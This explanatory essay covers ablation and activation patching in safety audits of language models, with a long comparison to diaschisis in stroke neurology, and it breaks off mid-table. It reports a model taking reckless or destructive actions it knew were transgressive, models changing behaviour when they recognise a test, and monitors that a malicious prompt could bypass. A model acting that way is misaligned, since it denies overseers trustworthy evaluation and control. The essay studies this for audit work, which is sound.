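# Separating local mechanism from remote disruption in ablation-based safety audits

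## What an ablation study claims about a safety mechanism

An ablation study switches off part of a neural network and records what the network does worse as a result. Neurologists have long reasoned the same way, inferring what a brain region does from the abilities patients lose when it is damaged. Safety researchers now use ablation to find which parts of a language model produce its refusals of harmful requests, or its recognition that a conversation is a test.

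A deficit after an ablation can have two causes. The missing part may have supplied something the behaviour needs, or the rest of the model, though intact, may be failing because it now receives inputs unlike any in normal use. Neurologists have studied the second possibility since the early twentieth century under the name diaschisis.

### Components and the residual stream

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention block and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. The attention block has several attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another's. The MLP block contains thousands of neurons and works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model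 converts the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next.

For ablation, the important thing is how the blocks connect. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described a transformer as a set of parts that all read from and add to one running sum, the residual stream:

stream after a layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

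The stream does no processing of its own, so whatever a block writes stays there for every later block to read, unless a later block cancels it by writing the negative. A head in layer 3 can therefore directly affect an MLP block in layer 30. Ablation is easy to carry out because a researcher can change one term of the sum without changing the other terms of that layer, but the result is hard to interpret because every later block works from the altered sum.

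A component is any part of the model that a researcher can intervene on separately. Researchers usually choose attention heads and whole MLP blocks. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, counted between 234 and 1,188 of these heads and blocks in the small open models they studied, and between 229,376 and 350,208 individual neurons. A direction in activation space, meaning a pattern across the numbers in the residual stream, is also a component, even though many blocks may write to it.

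### Ablation and activation patching

To ablate a component, a researcher runs the model but replaces the component's output with a value that does not depend on the current input in the normal way, such as zeros, the component's average output, or its output on unrelated text. The weights do not change. The researcher then compares the result with a clean run, which uses the same input with no intervention. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) measured the change in the logit of the token the model had ranked first. A study of refusal would more likely count refusals over a set of harmful prompts.

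Activation patching is a more controlled version of ablation. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Many components that affect this answer have nothing to do with landmarks. Some track that the sentence is in English, and ablating those could also spoil the answer. So the researcher picks a second prompt that differs only in the landmark, "The Louvre is in", runs the model on it and saves the activations. The researcher then reruns the Colosseum prompt, replacing one component's activation with its saved Louvre value. If the logit for "Rome" falls and the logit for "Paris" rises, that component carries information about the landmark. The researcher repeats this for every component of interest. Replacing the Louvre prompt with an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would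 locate the components that track language.

Patching can run in two directions. Noising puts an activation from a "corrupted" prompt, one that does not elicit the behaviour, into a clean run to test whether the behaviour breaks. Denoising puts a clean activation into a corrupted run to test whether the behaviour returns. Researchers usually treat noising as a test of necessity and denoising as a test of sufficiency. The documentation for *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score a language model's answers during training, describes them the same way.

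Necessity and sufficiency do not imply each other. Heimersheim and Nanda show why with a toy circuit. If the output needs both A and B, noising either one breaks it, while denoising either one alone restores nothing. If either A or B is enough, noising one has no effect and denoising one restores the output. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) gives a real example of the second pattern, in a transformer that had learned to copy the last item of a sequence. Removing the attention in its second layer left the copying largely intact, so that attention was not necessary. But giving the same attention inputs from a clean run during a corrupted run restored accuracy to the clean level. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that the quantities behind sufficiency and necessity are mostly unrelated and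 that neither limits the other without further assumptions.

When an ablation causes a deficit, researchers usually conclude that the behaviour depends on the component. This is a claim that the component is necessary, but the experiment shows only that the model behaves differently after one particular intervention. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) objects to a similar inference in patching studies, where researchers change a set of components, see the behaviour change, and call the set "the" mechanism. A necessity claim describes what would have happened without the component, and it has no definite meaning until someone specifies what stays fixed. An auditor would like the rest of the model to keep working normally, but ablation guarantees only that the rest of the model's weights stay fixed.

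### What a safety audit wants to know

A safety audit tests whether a model that behaves well under test will also behave well in use. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) follows earlier work in defining an alignment audit more narrowly, as a search for hidden objectives in a model that seems well behaved. Observing the model's behaviour cannot settle either question if the model can detect that it is being observed. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model's outputs so often stated that it was being tested.

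Auditors therefore also examine models' internals, and what they find now influences decisions about real models. In June 2026 the AI developer Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos 5 model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. It also reported that analyses of the model's internals indicated the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that August, relies partly on the company's alignment assessment to argue against severe hidden misalignment. The report acknowledges, as a limitation, that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

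An auditor uses ablation to learn which parts of a model produce refusal, honesty or awareness of being tested, and then whether anyone can rely on monitoring or editing those parts. Monitoring a component, strengthening it or barring later training from changing it is useful only if that component helps produce the behaviour.

Awareness of being tested is an awkward case because the auditor wants to remove it and see how the model behaves when it doesn't recognise a test. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* that a drop in refusals after such an intervention has at least two explanations. The model may have been refusing because it recognised the test, or the intervention may have overlapped with the parts that control refusal directly. In the second case, the result provides little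 evidence about what awareness does.

In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) noted that Anthropic's investigators had found test awareness shaping a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, and complained that the company gave little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, that awareness changed the model's behaviour. Estimating this by ablation would require an intervention that removes the awareness and leaves everything else working.

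### Two errors and their costs

Ablation can lead an auditor to conclude that a component is necessary for a safety behaviour when it isn't. Suppose that zeroing an early MLP block stops a model from refusing. The auditor reports that refusal depends on the block, and the developer builds a monitor that reads its activations. If the block had no role in refusal, and zeroing it only disrupted the later layers, then the monitor is in the wrong place. A malicious prompt could suppress refusal elsewhere in the model while the monitor's readings stayed normal. The mistake may be worse with evaluation awareness. If an ablated model stops mentioning tests, the auditor may conclude that it no longer recognises them and treat its behaviour as a preview of deployment. But if the model stopped because the ablation degraded its reasoning in general, its behaviour is poor evidence of how the intact model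 would act when deployed.

Li and Subramani's results suggest that this problem occurs in practice. They identified the heads and MLP blocks that mattered most for each of six tasks, such as addition and multiple-choice science questions. For most tasks, ablating that set did more harm than ablating a random set of the same size and make-up, so the set passed the test of necessity. But ablating another task's set often did about as much harm. They say their findings apply less directly to safety interventions on directions in activation space than to interventions on whole components.

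The opposite error is to call a necessary part dispensable. The usual cause is compensation, a change in other components that offsets the ablation. In the 7-billion-parameter model that McGrath and colleagues studied, the deficit from ablating a layer was smaller than the layer's direct contribution to the output for most layers and prompts. They had expected large deficits, because ablation removes that contribution and may also disrupt later layers. When they ablated one attention layer, a later one often made up for part of what was lost. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating parts already push against the ablated part in the clean run, rather than switching on in response, and that the ablation removes what they were pushing against. On either account, the deficit understates what the component was doing.

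Suppose two attention heads can each trigger a refusal alone. An auditor who ablates them one at a time finds no deficit either time, and a developer who then prunes both as surplus ends up with a model that does not refuse. Each experiment correctly showed that one head is not needed while the other is running, but the auditor wrongly concluded that it is not needed at all. The same mistake could lead an auditor looking for the source of a hidden objective to rule out the component responsible.

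### Local loss and remote disruption

Local loss is the part of a deficit caused by losing the information or computation that the component supplies on natural inputs, wherever in the model later components use it. Remote disruption is the part caused by intact later components malfunctioning because the ablation has put them in an abnormal state. If a newspaper loses its weather desk, it prints no forecast, which is local loss. If the layout software then crashes on the empty page and the sports section also fails to print, that is remote disruption, and it doesn't show that the weather desk wrote the sports section.

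"Local" describes where the cause of the deficit lies, though the effect may reach distant parts of the model. For example, suppose a head in layer 10 writes a signal into the residual stream that a request is harmful, and an MLP block in layer 20 reads this signal and pushes the output towards a refusal. If the head is ablated, the model complies. The whole effect passes through the MLP block, but the block is working normally, as it would for any request that arrives without the signal. The deficit is local loss because the head is a real part of the refusal mechanism.

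Suppose a block in layer 5 writes nearly the same large vector to the residual stream on every input, harmful or not. Later layers rescale the stream before they read it, so zeroing the block changes the size of everything else they read. The MLP block in layer 20 may then receive inputs far outside its training distribution and produce nonsense, causing the model to fail to refuse. This failure is remote disruption, because the ablated block carried no information about harm and holding its output at the usual value would have left refusal intact.

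An auditor who sees only the refusal rate cannot distinguish these cases. Tracing the route of the effect does not help, because it runs through the same MLP block in both. McGrath and colleagues use the standard causal term "indirect effect" for any effect that reaches the output through later components. An indirect effect can consist of local loss, remote disruption or both. Auditors who dismissed all indirect effects as artefacts would miss much of the real mechanism, because early components often act by passing information to later ones.

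*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) makes the closest published distinction to this one, separating "deletion" from "spoofing". Deletion removes information about the input that later computation uses, which is local loss. In spoofing, the replacement value inserts information of its own. That information may conflict with the rest of the stream and put the model in a state that no training input produced, which is remote disruption. It may instead lead the model to treat the input as a different input. This case fits neither local loss nor remote disruption well, because the later components are working properly on false information, but it can also enlarge a deficit without showing that the behaviour needed the ablated component.

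With compensation included, the accounts look roughly like this:

measured deficit = local loss + remote disruption − compensation

The terms can depend on one another, so the sum is only a bookkeeping aid. It still shows why neither a large nor a small deficit can be interpreted on its own. Only local loss supports the necessity claim an auditor wants to make, but the experiment measures only the total.

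The other terms can be large. Li and Janson tested GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, on sentences that it must finish with the right person's name. They compared replacing a component's output with zeros and replacing it with the constant that did the least damage. Neither replacement carries any information about the input. For the median component, the least damaging constant caused only 11.1% of the deficit that zeros caused, so nearly nine tenths of the zero-ablation deficit came from disruption the zeros introduced. GPT-2 small is a tiny model and the task has nothing to do with safety, so the figure may not carry over to refusal or evaluation awareness. Audits of those behaviors still need to determine how much of a measured deficit is local loss and how much is remote disruption.

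## How a brain lesion impairs distant regions

Neurologists suspected remote disruption long before anyone could measure activity in a living brain. In 1861 the American physician John Call Dalton noted that pigeons with damage to the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that coordinates movement, were very clumsy at first and then recovered well. He thought the surviving parts of the cerebellum might have taken over from the lost parts, or the injury might have temporarily depressed surviving parts that had done the coordinating all along. If the second explanation is right, the early clumsiness is poor evidence of what the lost tissue did.

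Constantin von Monakow, a neurologist in Zurich, built a theory on the second explanation. He introduced the word "diaschisis", from the Greek for "to split", in 1902, although later papers often date it to his fullest account in 1914 (Finger, Koehler and Jagella, 2004, *The Monakow Concept of Diaschisis*). He thought that brain regions work together in units joined by nerve fibres. When an injury destroys one region, the regions its fibres lead to suddenly stop responding, which he called "functional standstill". This happens only where fibres from the damaged area enter intact grey matter, and it usually wears off within hours or days.

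Von Monakow did not count the effects of swelling, pressure or changes in blood flow as diaschisis. These also follow an injury, but their effects are wider, for example on breathing and consciousness. He thought the distant region became less active because it had lost something that normally kept it excitable, not because the damaged area actively inhibited it.

Von Monakow used the theory to explain why right-handed people sometimes lose their speech for a while after an injury to the right hemisphere, even though speech depends mainly on the left. He proposed that the damage had temporarily shut down the mirror-image area on the left. He concluded that finding the injury behind a symptom does not locate the function. He thought anyone using lesions to map the brain should wait until the temporary effects had gone, and that even the remaining symptoms might partly come from distant regions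 that had lost their connections.

He later allowed that diaschisis might sometimes be permanent. Hans-Lukas Teuber and other neuropsychologists thought this spoiled an elegant theory. Doctors also lost their main bedside sign for telling a remote effect from the loss of a function, since a permanent deficit could now be either.

### The modern classification

In *Diaschisis*, Carrera and Tononi (2014) defined the term as changes in brain physiology that a focal injury directly causes in areas distant from it. They added that these changes should correlate with behaviour and tend to return to normal over time. They divided diaschisis into focal forms, which affect a particular region, and non-focal forms, which affect the connections between regions.

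Diaschisis at rest is a drop in an intact region's energy use while the person is not performing a task. The best-known example is crossed cerebellar diaschisis, in which a stroke in one cerebral hemisphere reduces energy use and blood flow in the opposite half of the cerebellum.

Functional diaschisis appears when the distant region has to respond to something. Carrera and Tononi describe a patient with damage to the left putamen, a structure deep in the brain. The patient's right cerebellum looked normal at rest but responded weakly when the patient moved the right hand.

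The same region can respond in one task but only weakly in another. Price and colleagues (2001) scanned four patients with damage to Broca's area, a frontal region involved in speech. During reading, an intact region low in the temporal lobe responded weakly. In one of the patients, that region did respond during a task about word meanings. It apparently still worked, but during reading it no longer received the input that Broca's area normally supplies. Price and colleagues called this "dynamic diaschisis".

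This case matters for the comparison with ablation because it looks like local loss. The temporal region was inactive because it lacked information, and it showed no sign of malfunctioning. "Diaschisis" therefore covers more than remote disruption, and inactivity in a distant region does not establish whether the region was disrupted or only lacked information.

A patient known as SM shows how far the effects of a small lesion may reach. A car accident at 18 left him with a lesion of about one cubic centimetre in the right hemisphere and visual agnosia, an inability to recognise objects by sight despite normal basic vision. He could name 61% of pictures of everyday objects, compared with 97% for healthy controls. When researchers cut each picture into four squares and shuffled them, he scored 9% and the controls about 80%. In an early scan, the matching region of his intact left hemisphere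 responded normally when he only looked at objects, but abnormally when he had to tell them apart.

In *Lesion-network mapping in task-dependent frequencies uncovers remote consequences of focal damage*, Chamanzar, Freud and colleagues (2025) recorded SM's brain activity with scalp electrodes (electroencephalography, or EEG) while he viewed increasingly scrambled pictures. They measured how steeply the activity changed with the scrambling. The slope was abnormally shallow at most frequencies in the damaged hemisphere, but only in the theta band (4 to 8 cycles per second) in the intact one. SM was 47 by then, and nobody had recorded his brain activity before the accident, so decades of reorganisation could also have produced the difference.

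The non-focal forms are newer. In connectional diaschisis, a lesion changes the coupling between two regions of a network, even though it may have damaged neither. Researchers estimate this coupling from how closely the regions' activity rises and falls together (functional connectivity) or from how much one region appears to influence the other (effective connectivity). Connectomal diaschisis is a change in the organisation of the brain's whole network. When Carrera and Tononi proposed this category, most of the evidence for it came from simulated lesions.

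### From lost input to depressed activity

Crossed cerebellar diaschisis shows the mechanism most clearly because the fibres involved are well known. They run from the cerebral cortex to the pons, a relay in the brainstem, and from there to the opposite side of the cerebellum. Their signals are excitatory, meaning they make the receiving cells more likely to fire.

A stroke in the cortex cuts off this excitatory input. The cerebellar cells still receive inhibition from their neighbours but less excitation, so they fire less. They then need less oxygen and glucose, and blood flow falls with the demand. *Diaschisis as Cerebello-Cortical Loop Dysfunction in Acute Ischemic Stroke* (Sheng, Jia and Naeije, 2026) describes the resulting tissue as structurally intact but "offline".

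Much the same should happen within the cortex, where long-range fibres are almost exclusively excitatory. Páscoa dos Santos and Verschure (2022) argue in *Excitatory-Inhibitory Homeostasis and Diaschisis* that cortical cells deprived of excitation then gradually adjust their synapses to restore the balance between excitation and inhibition, mainly by weakening local inhibition. Their evidence includes rat experiments and scans of stroke patients in which receptors for the inhibitory transmitter GABA became scarcer. This adjustment then alters activity elsewhere in the network. If they are right, a scan taken weeks after a stroke reflects both the original loss of input and the brain's response to it.

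A lesion can also make distant tissue more active. Each hemisphere partly restrains the other through the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of fibres between them. These fibres are excitatory, but many drive inhibitory cells on the far side. Damage to one hemisphere can release the other from this restraint, and in animals the increased responses appear within minutes. Von Monakow's definition allowed only for reduced activity, but Carrera and Tononi include such increases.

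Reduced firing in intact tissue can impair behaviour. Sheng and colleagues cite work by Fields and colleagues on the decline of movement with age. Purkinje cells, which carry the output of the cerebellar cortex, fired less although few had died, and restoring their firing improved movement. This supports the last step of the mechanism in principle, but the experiment studied ageing rather than a stroke or other distant lesion.

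### How often scans find it

Von Monakow inferred diaschisis from symptoms. Modern researchers look for it in measurements of the brain itself, although most methods measure neural firing only indirectly. Positron emission tomography (PET) uses radioactive tracers to follow glucose use, oxygen use or blood flow. Perfusion scans measure only blood flow. Functional MRI detects changes in blood oxygen, which usually follow neural activity.

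Blood flow is an imperfect measure of brain activity. In one rat study that Carrera and Tononi describe, a cortical stroke lowered energy use in the thalamus and striatum, two structures deep in the brain, without significantly lowering their blood flow. In other rats, neuronal firing fell more than blood flow did. A scan that measures blood flow could therefore miss part of the affected tissue.

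A newer MRI method tests how the tissue reacts to carbon dioxide, which widens blood vessels. The increased blood flow normally washes out deoxygenated blood and raises the MRI signal. An underactive cerebellum uses less oxygen, so it has less deoxygenated blood to wash out and the signal rises less. According to *Deciphering Crossed Cerebellar Diaschisis in Patients with Large-Vessel Occlusion Acute Ischemic Stroke*, this method is about as sensitive as PET with radioactive water.

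Jia, Sheng and Naeije (2025), in *Prevalence and Imaging Correlates of Cerebral Diaschisis After Ischemic Stroke*, pooled 66 studies with 3,021 patients. Ischaemic strokes are those in which a blocked vessel starves tissue of blood. Overall, 53% of patients had diaschisis (95% confidence interval 47–58%). The figure for the crossed cerebellar form, by far the most studied, was 49%. Results differed widely between imaging methods:

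| Method | Studies | Patients | Pooled prevalence (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arterial spin labelling MRI (blood flow) | 4 | 181 | 67% (48–86%) |
| PET (metabolism or blood flow) | 14 | 297 | 58% (46–70%) |
| Xenon-enhanced CT (blood flow) | 2 | 38 | 55% (6–104%) |
| SPECT (blood flow, radioactive tracer) | 30 | 959 | 53% (45–60%) |
| CT perfusion (blood flow) | 10 | 1,066 | 49% (40–59%) |
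| Functional MRI (blood oxygen) | 3 | 66 | 42% (31–52%) |
| Contrast perfusion MRI (blood flow) | 3 | 414 | 28% (9–48%) |

The upper limit for xenon CT is impossible because there was so little data. Estimates from individual studies ranged from 16% to 91%. Jia and colleagues attribute most of this spread to the imaging method, and some to differences in the threshold for calling a region depressed, the time since the stroke, and the size and location of the lesion. Age had no measurable effect, and severity had only a small one.

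The ranking of methods may partly reflect the choice of patients. All three contrast MRI studies, which gave the lowest prevalence, scanned patients early and did not involve blockages of large vessels. In the CT perfusion and PET studies, prevalence was higher when the strokes involved large vessels. Jia and colleagues treat 53% as an average over very different studies and warn against applying it to any particular group of patients.

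*Crossed cerebellar diaschisis on CT perfusion in large vessel occlusion stroke* (Naccarato, Ricci and colleagues, 2026) reports the condition in 216 of 256 patients (84.4%) with large-vessel strokes. Specialists judged the scans by eye, and a visible abnormality in just one of several blood-flow maps was enough if it ran through three consecutive slices. The paper also mentions an earlier CT study in which 12.5% of a comparison group had abnormal cerebellar blood flow but no such deficit in the rest of the brain. Some abnormalities counted as diaschisis on scans may therefore have nothing to do with a lesion.

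### Recordings minutes after a disconnection

Scans taken days after a stroke cannot easily separate the immediate effect of lost input from swelling or later adjustment. In *Immediate neural impact and incomplete compensation after semantic hub disconnection*, Kocsis, Jenison and colleagues (2023) came much closer to isolating the immediate effect by recording directly from the brains of two patients with epilepsy shortly before and after surgeons disconnected the left anterior temporal lobe. The surgeons had to disconnect it to reach the tissue where the seizures began. This lobe may be a hub for knowledge of meanings, and fibres link it to both the auditory cortex and the frontal language areas.

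The patients were awake and listened to sentences that set up an expectation about the last word, such as "In New York there's the Central…". The last word began with a sound between the "b" of "bark" and the "p" of "park". The electrodes were in the auditory cortex and the inferior frontal gyrus, which includes Broca's area. The surgery left the main pathway between these areas intact. The second round of recordings started about 23 minutes after the disconnection.

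After the surgery, some distant responses grew and others shrank. In Heschl's gyrus, where sound first reaches the cortex, fast activity (70 to 150 cycles per second) in response to the final word rose sharply in both patients. In the next stage of auditory processing, responses to the word mostly fell. Heschl's gyrus had also responded differently to words that fitted the sentence and words that did not, but this difference almost disappeared after the surgery. The timing of the earliest response to the speech sounds in Heschl's gyrus hardly changed.

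Kocsis and colleagues concluded that simple disruption could not explain this pattern. They favour an account based on predictive coding, the theory that higher regions send predictions to sensory regions, which respond mainly to input the predictions missed. Without predictions from the temporal lobe, the auditory cortex would respond strongly to every word and no longer distinguish expected words from unexpected ones.

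The change is local loss if the auditory cortex was working as usual with one input missing, and remote disruption if the disconnection left it overexcitable. The preserved timing and the specific loss of the expectation effect favour local loss, but two patients are too few to settle the question.

Coupling between regions mostly weakened, but some connections strengthened, which Kocsis and colleagues interpret as an attempt at compensation. Stronger coupling alone is weak evidence of compensation. The expectation effect did not return, and the increases seemed to start from the frontal lobe in one patient and from the temporal lobe in the other.

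The link to behaviour is also weak. Two months later, both patients relied less on the actual sound when choosing between "b" and "p", but one had become biased towards "p" and the other towards "b". The patient biased towards "p" had also lost more tissue in a later step of the same operation.

Kocsis, Calmus and colleagues (2026), in *Immediate to longer-term neurophysiological impact of acute neural network disruption*, added a third patient, who had surgery on the right side, and found that neither performance nor remote activity had fully returned to its earlier level after 6 to 14 months. They also measured how steeply the power of the brain's signals falls as frequency rises, a rough marker of the balance between excitation and inhibition. Immediately after surgery, this slope became shallower in one patient and steeper in another, with no significant change in the third, though sedatives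 may have affected those readings. In EEG recordings at two months and at 6 to 14 months, the slope had become steeper in all three patients, mainly on the side of the surgery, which may mean more inhibition or less excitation there. By then, the brain's own adjustments could have contributed to the change.

### Does the remote change cause the symptoms?

The evidence of distant effects is best for lesions below the cortex. Carrera and Tononi describe a patient who developed severe amnesia after a stroke in the left anterior thalamus. Glucose use had dropped in the posterior cingulate cortex, which receives fibres from the anterior thalamus. Strokes in certain other parts of the thalamus lower blood flow in the frontal cortex and leave patients apathetic, much as direct damage to that cortex does. Most of this evidence comes from single cases and small series.

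The evidence that lesions in the cortex cause symptoms by disrupting distant regions is weak. Carrera and Tononi found no definite symptom of crossed cerebellar diaschisis in people or animals. In some patients, metabolism in the opposite hemisphere fell days or weeks after the stroke, while the patients were recovering.

The large series from Naccarato and colleagues suggests the same. Symptom severity on admission correlated only weakly with the degree of cerebellar depression (0.15), accounting for about 2% of its variation. Patients with diaschisis were more disabled after three months, but diaschisis did not predict disability once the analysis adjusted for factors such as age and initial severity. It did predict disability among patients who had not improved early, but this was one of several subgroup analyses and the result was only narrowly significant (p = 0.042). Sheng and colleagues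 are more optimistic about diaschisis as a predictor, citing research that links persistent cerebellar depression to poorer outcomes.

Connectivity between brain regions tracks patients' impairments more closely. He and colleagues (2007) studied 11 patients with strokes in the right cortex and found weakened coupling between the parietal lobes of the two hemispheres. Patients with weaker coupling had worse attention, and the coupling later recovered. After strokes below the cortex, the supplementary motor area, which helps plan movements, tended to have a weaker influence on the primary motor cortex in patients with worse movement.

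These results have limits too. In a study that Páscoa dos Santos and Verschure review, changes in connectivity predicted the recovery of memory and language well, but the site of the lesion better predicted movement and vision problems. Studies also disagree on whether stronger coupling within a hemisphere is a good or a bad sign. Carrera and Tononi's definition of diaschisis requires a correlation with behaviour, so it would be circular to count that correlation as evidence that diaschisis matters. The definition also strictly excludes changes that lack such a correlation, so crossed cerebellar diaschisis, the textbook example, should probably not count.

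Even a strong correlation between remote changes and symptoms would not show that the remote changes cause the symptoms. A larger stroke destroys more tissue and cuts more fibres, so it can cause both separately. Naccarato and colleagues found diaschisis more often in patients with a larger volume of tissue poorly supplied with blood. The symptoms may also cause the remote changes, since a patient who cannot move a hand uses the regions that control it less. Some remote changes may be compensation, in which case removing them would make the patient worse. Finger and colleagues add that swelling, cell death and changes in brain chemistry overlap in the first days, which makes it very hard to isolate one cause.

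The obvious way to test whether a remote change causes symptoms is to reverse it and see whether the patient improves. Carrera and Tononi regard this test as decisive for the concept. Researchers have tried it with magnetic or electrical stimulation through the skull, mostly to quieten the overactive motor cortex on the side opposite a stroke. Results up to 2014 conflicted and showed no clear benefit. Differences in the dose or timing of the stimulation may explain this, but the causal claim still lacks its most important evidence.

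### Where the comparison with models holds

Lesions and ablations both remove an input that the intact parts developed with. A brain region develops while constantly exchanging signals with its neighbours, and the later layers of a transformer learn their weights while earlier layers add their usual contributions to the residual stream. The weak clinical correlations are a reason not to assume that an abnormal activation in a later layer after an ablation caused the change in behaviour.

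Much of the biology does not carry over to models. A model has no metabolism, so it has no equivalent of swelling or failing blood supply, and researchers do not need to infer its activity from blood flow. A neuron that has lost its excitation tends to stop firing, whereas an MLP block given an unusual input still computes an output, which may be large and wrong. Brain regions are also linked in loops, so a disturbance can return to where it began, but within a single forward pass (the computation that produces one token), an ablation can affect only later steps.

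A model also does not heal during a forward pass, because its weights stay fixed. The compensation that McGrath and colleagues observed came from computation the model already had. Von Monakow's advice to wait for the temporary effects to pass does not help an auditor, because an ablated model is as disturbed on its thousandth run as on its first.

An auditor has more access to a model than any neurologist has had to a brain. Kocsis and colleagues had a few electrodes in two patients and one chance to record. An auditor can read every activation, undo the ablation exactly, and repeat the experiment on thousands of prompts. The auditor can also restore one later component to its clean-run activation while leaving the ablation in place, a test that brain stimulation only approximates. If the behaviour returns, the ablation disrupted it through that component, whether the component was malfunctioning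 or only lacked information.

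## Dividing an ablation's effect into parts

A toy model with three parts shows how an ablation can make an irrelevant component look necessary. A constant component writes 4 on every input. An answer component writes t, which is +1 if the right answer is "yes" and −1 if it is "no". A later unit adds the two numbers, subtracts 3, and applies a ReLU, a common operation in neural networks that outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

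output = ReLU(4 + t − 3)

The output is 2 for "yes" and 0 for "no". If a researcher sets the constant component to zero, the unit computes ReLU(t − 3), which is 0 in both cases, so the model's output no longer distinguishes "yes" from "no". By the usual reasoning, the behaviour depends on the constant component, even though that component writes the same number whatever the answer is and so carries no information about it. Setting the component to its average, which is also 4, leaves the behaviour intact.

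Zeroing the answer component also breaks the model, because the output becomes ReLU(4 + 0 − 3) = 1 in both cases. This deficit is local loss, since the unit no longer receives t. The deficit from zeroing the constant component is remote disruption, because the unit still receives t but subtracts 3, which is appropriate only when the 4 is present.

Real models may well contain offsets like this. In their study of GPT-2 small, *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) avoided zero ablation partly because later parts of the model might rely on a component's average output as a fixed offset. They had also found zero ablation noisy.

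Activation patching handles the constant component correctly, since swapping in its value from another input replaces 4 with 4. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* states that, in a model whose components add up, patching a component changes the output in proportion to the difference between its values on the two inputs. Ablating it changes the output in proportion to its value on one of them. The constant component has a difference of 0 and a value of 4, so only ablation changes the output. A companion paper, *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026), compared the two methods on a pretrained model and found a sizeable gap between their results in all five cases.

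### Direct and indirect effects

McGrath and colleagues divide an ablation's effect according to the route it takes to the output, using three quantities. The total effect is the change in the output when a researcher replaces a component's output and lets all later components recompute, as in an ordinary ablation. The direct effect is the change when the researcher makes the same replacement but freezes every other component at its clean-run value. The indirect effect is the change when the component keeps its clean output but all later components take their values from the ablated run.

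Even a component in an early layer can affect the output directly through the residual stream. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) give a simple method for measuring an attention head's direct and indirect effects. To measure the indirect effect, they ablate the head as usual, then remove the replacement from the residual stream at the end of the model and restore the original output. To measure the direct effect, they run the model unchanged and swap the replacement in for the head's original output only at the end.

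They used the recipe on a head that turns "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "2" into "3". When they replaced the head's output with its output on random text, text that called for the next item in a sequence accounted for 33% of the head's benefit by the direct route and about 6% of its benefit by the indirect route. They took this as some evidence that later components matter little to how the head does this job. But the percentages are shares of each benefit, so they don't show how large either benefit was.

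*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) describes the total effect as the sum of the direct and indirect effects. This is nearly right for a transformer's logits, because the final layer acts on a sum of terms and only the rescaling just before it makes each term's contribution depend on the others.

In the toy model, both ablations impair the behaviour only through the later unit. The output comes only from that unit, so freezing it at its clean-run value restores the behaviour after either ablation, and both components have a direct effect of zero. Deficits in real models can also be almost entirely indirect. In the language model McGrath and colleagues studied, ablating early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect.

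### The indirect-object task and path patching

Freezing every other component isolates only the direct route to the output. Path patching isolates any route a researcher chooses, such as the one from a particular head to a particular later head. Wang and colleagues developed it to find out how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. Li and Janson compared replacement values on the same name-completion task.

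Wang and colleagues scored the model by the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". This difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. They traced the behaviour to a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some of these heads detect that "John" has already appeared and pass this information to "S-inhibition" heads (S for the subject, John), which steer later heads away from that name. "Name mover" heads then copy the remaining name to the output. Two "negative name movers" lower the logit of the name the others promote, and eight "backup" heads can take over some of the copying.

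To test the path from one head to a later one, they first ran the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, and saved every activation. They then reran the original sentence with the earlier head's output taken from the other version and all other attention heads frozen at their saved values from the original sentence, so that only the MLP blocks recomputed. They recorded the input the later head would have received in this run. Finally, they ran the original sentence again, gave the later head the recorded input, and let everything after it recompute, so any fall in the score came through that one path.

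Working backwards from the output in this way, they identified three name mover heads, which strongly raised the score by the direct path, and four S-inhibition heads, which affected where the name movers attended.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. Take a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, that each add their output to a running sum. Written out in full, its output is

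f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x appears four times, once for each path through the network. A researcher can feed the original input to the paths that supposedly matter and a different input to the rest. If the explanation is right, the output hardly changes.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tried this on induction heads, which continue a pattern from earlier in the text. For example, they promote "athan" after "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N". The simplest published explanation accounted for only 28% of what these heads contributed in a small model. Including more paths through the first layer raised the figure to 49%.

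Path patching identifies the route of an effect, but not whether the components along it are working normally.

### Four runs instead of two

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) divides the effect by how much it depends on the rest of the model. It also uses "indirect" differently from McGrath and colleagues, for whom an indirect effect starts at the component and reaches the output through later components. Vaidyanathan and colleagues trace effects from the prompt and call an effect indirect if it passes through the component at all. Their "natural indirect effect" therefore includes everything the component does, by any route, and corresponds to what McGrath and colleagues call the total effect.

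Their method needs a clean prompt, a corrupted prompt and four runs. Two are ordinary runs, one on each prompt, and the other two are noising (labelled "removed" below) and denoising (labelled "restored"). The table gives the results for the two toy circuits from Heimersheim and Nanda. An output of 1 means the behaviour occurs.

| Run | Prompt | Component's activation | Output if both are needed | Output if either is enough |
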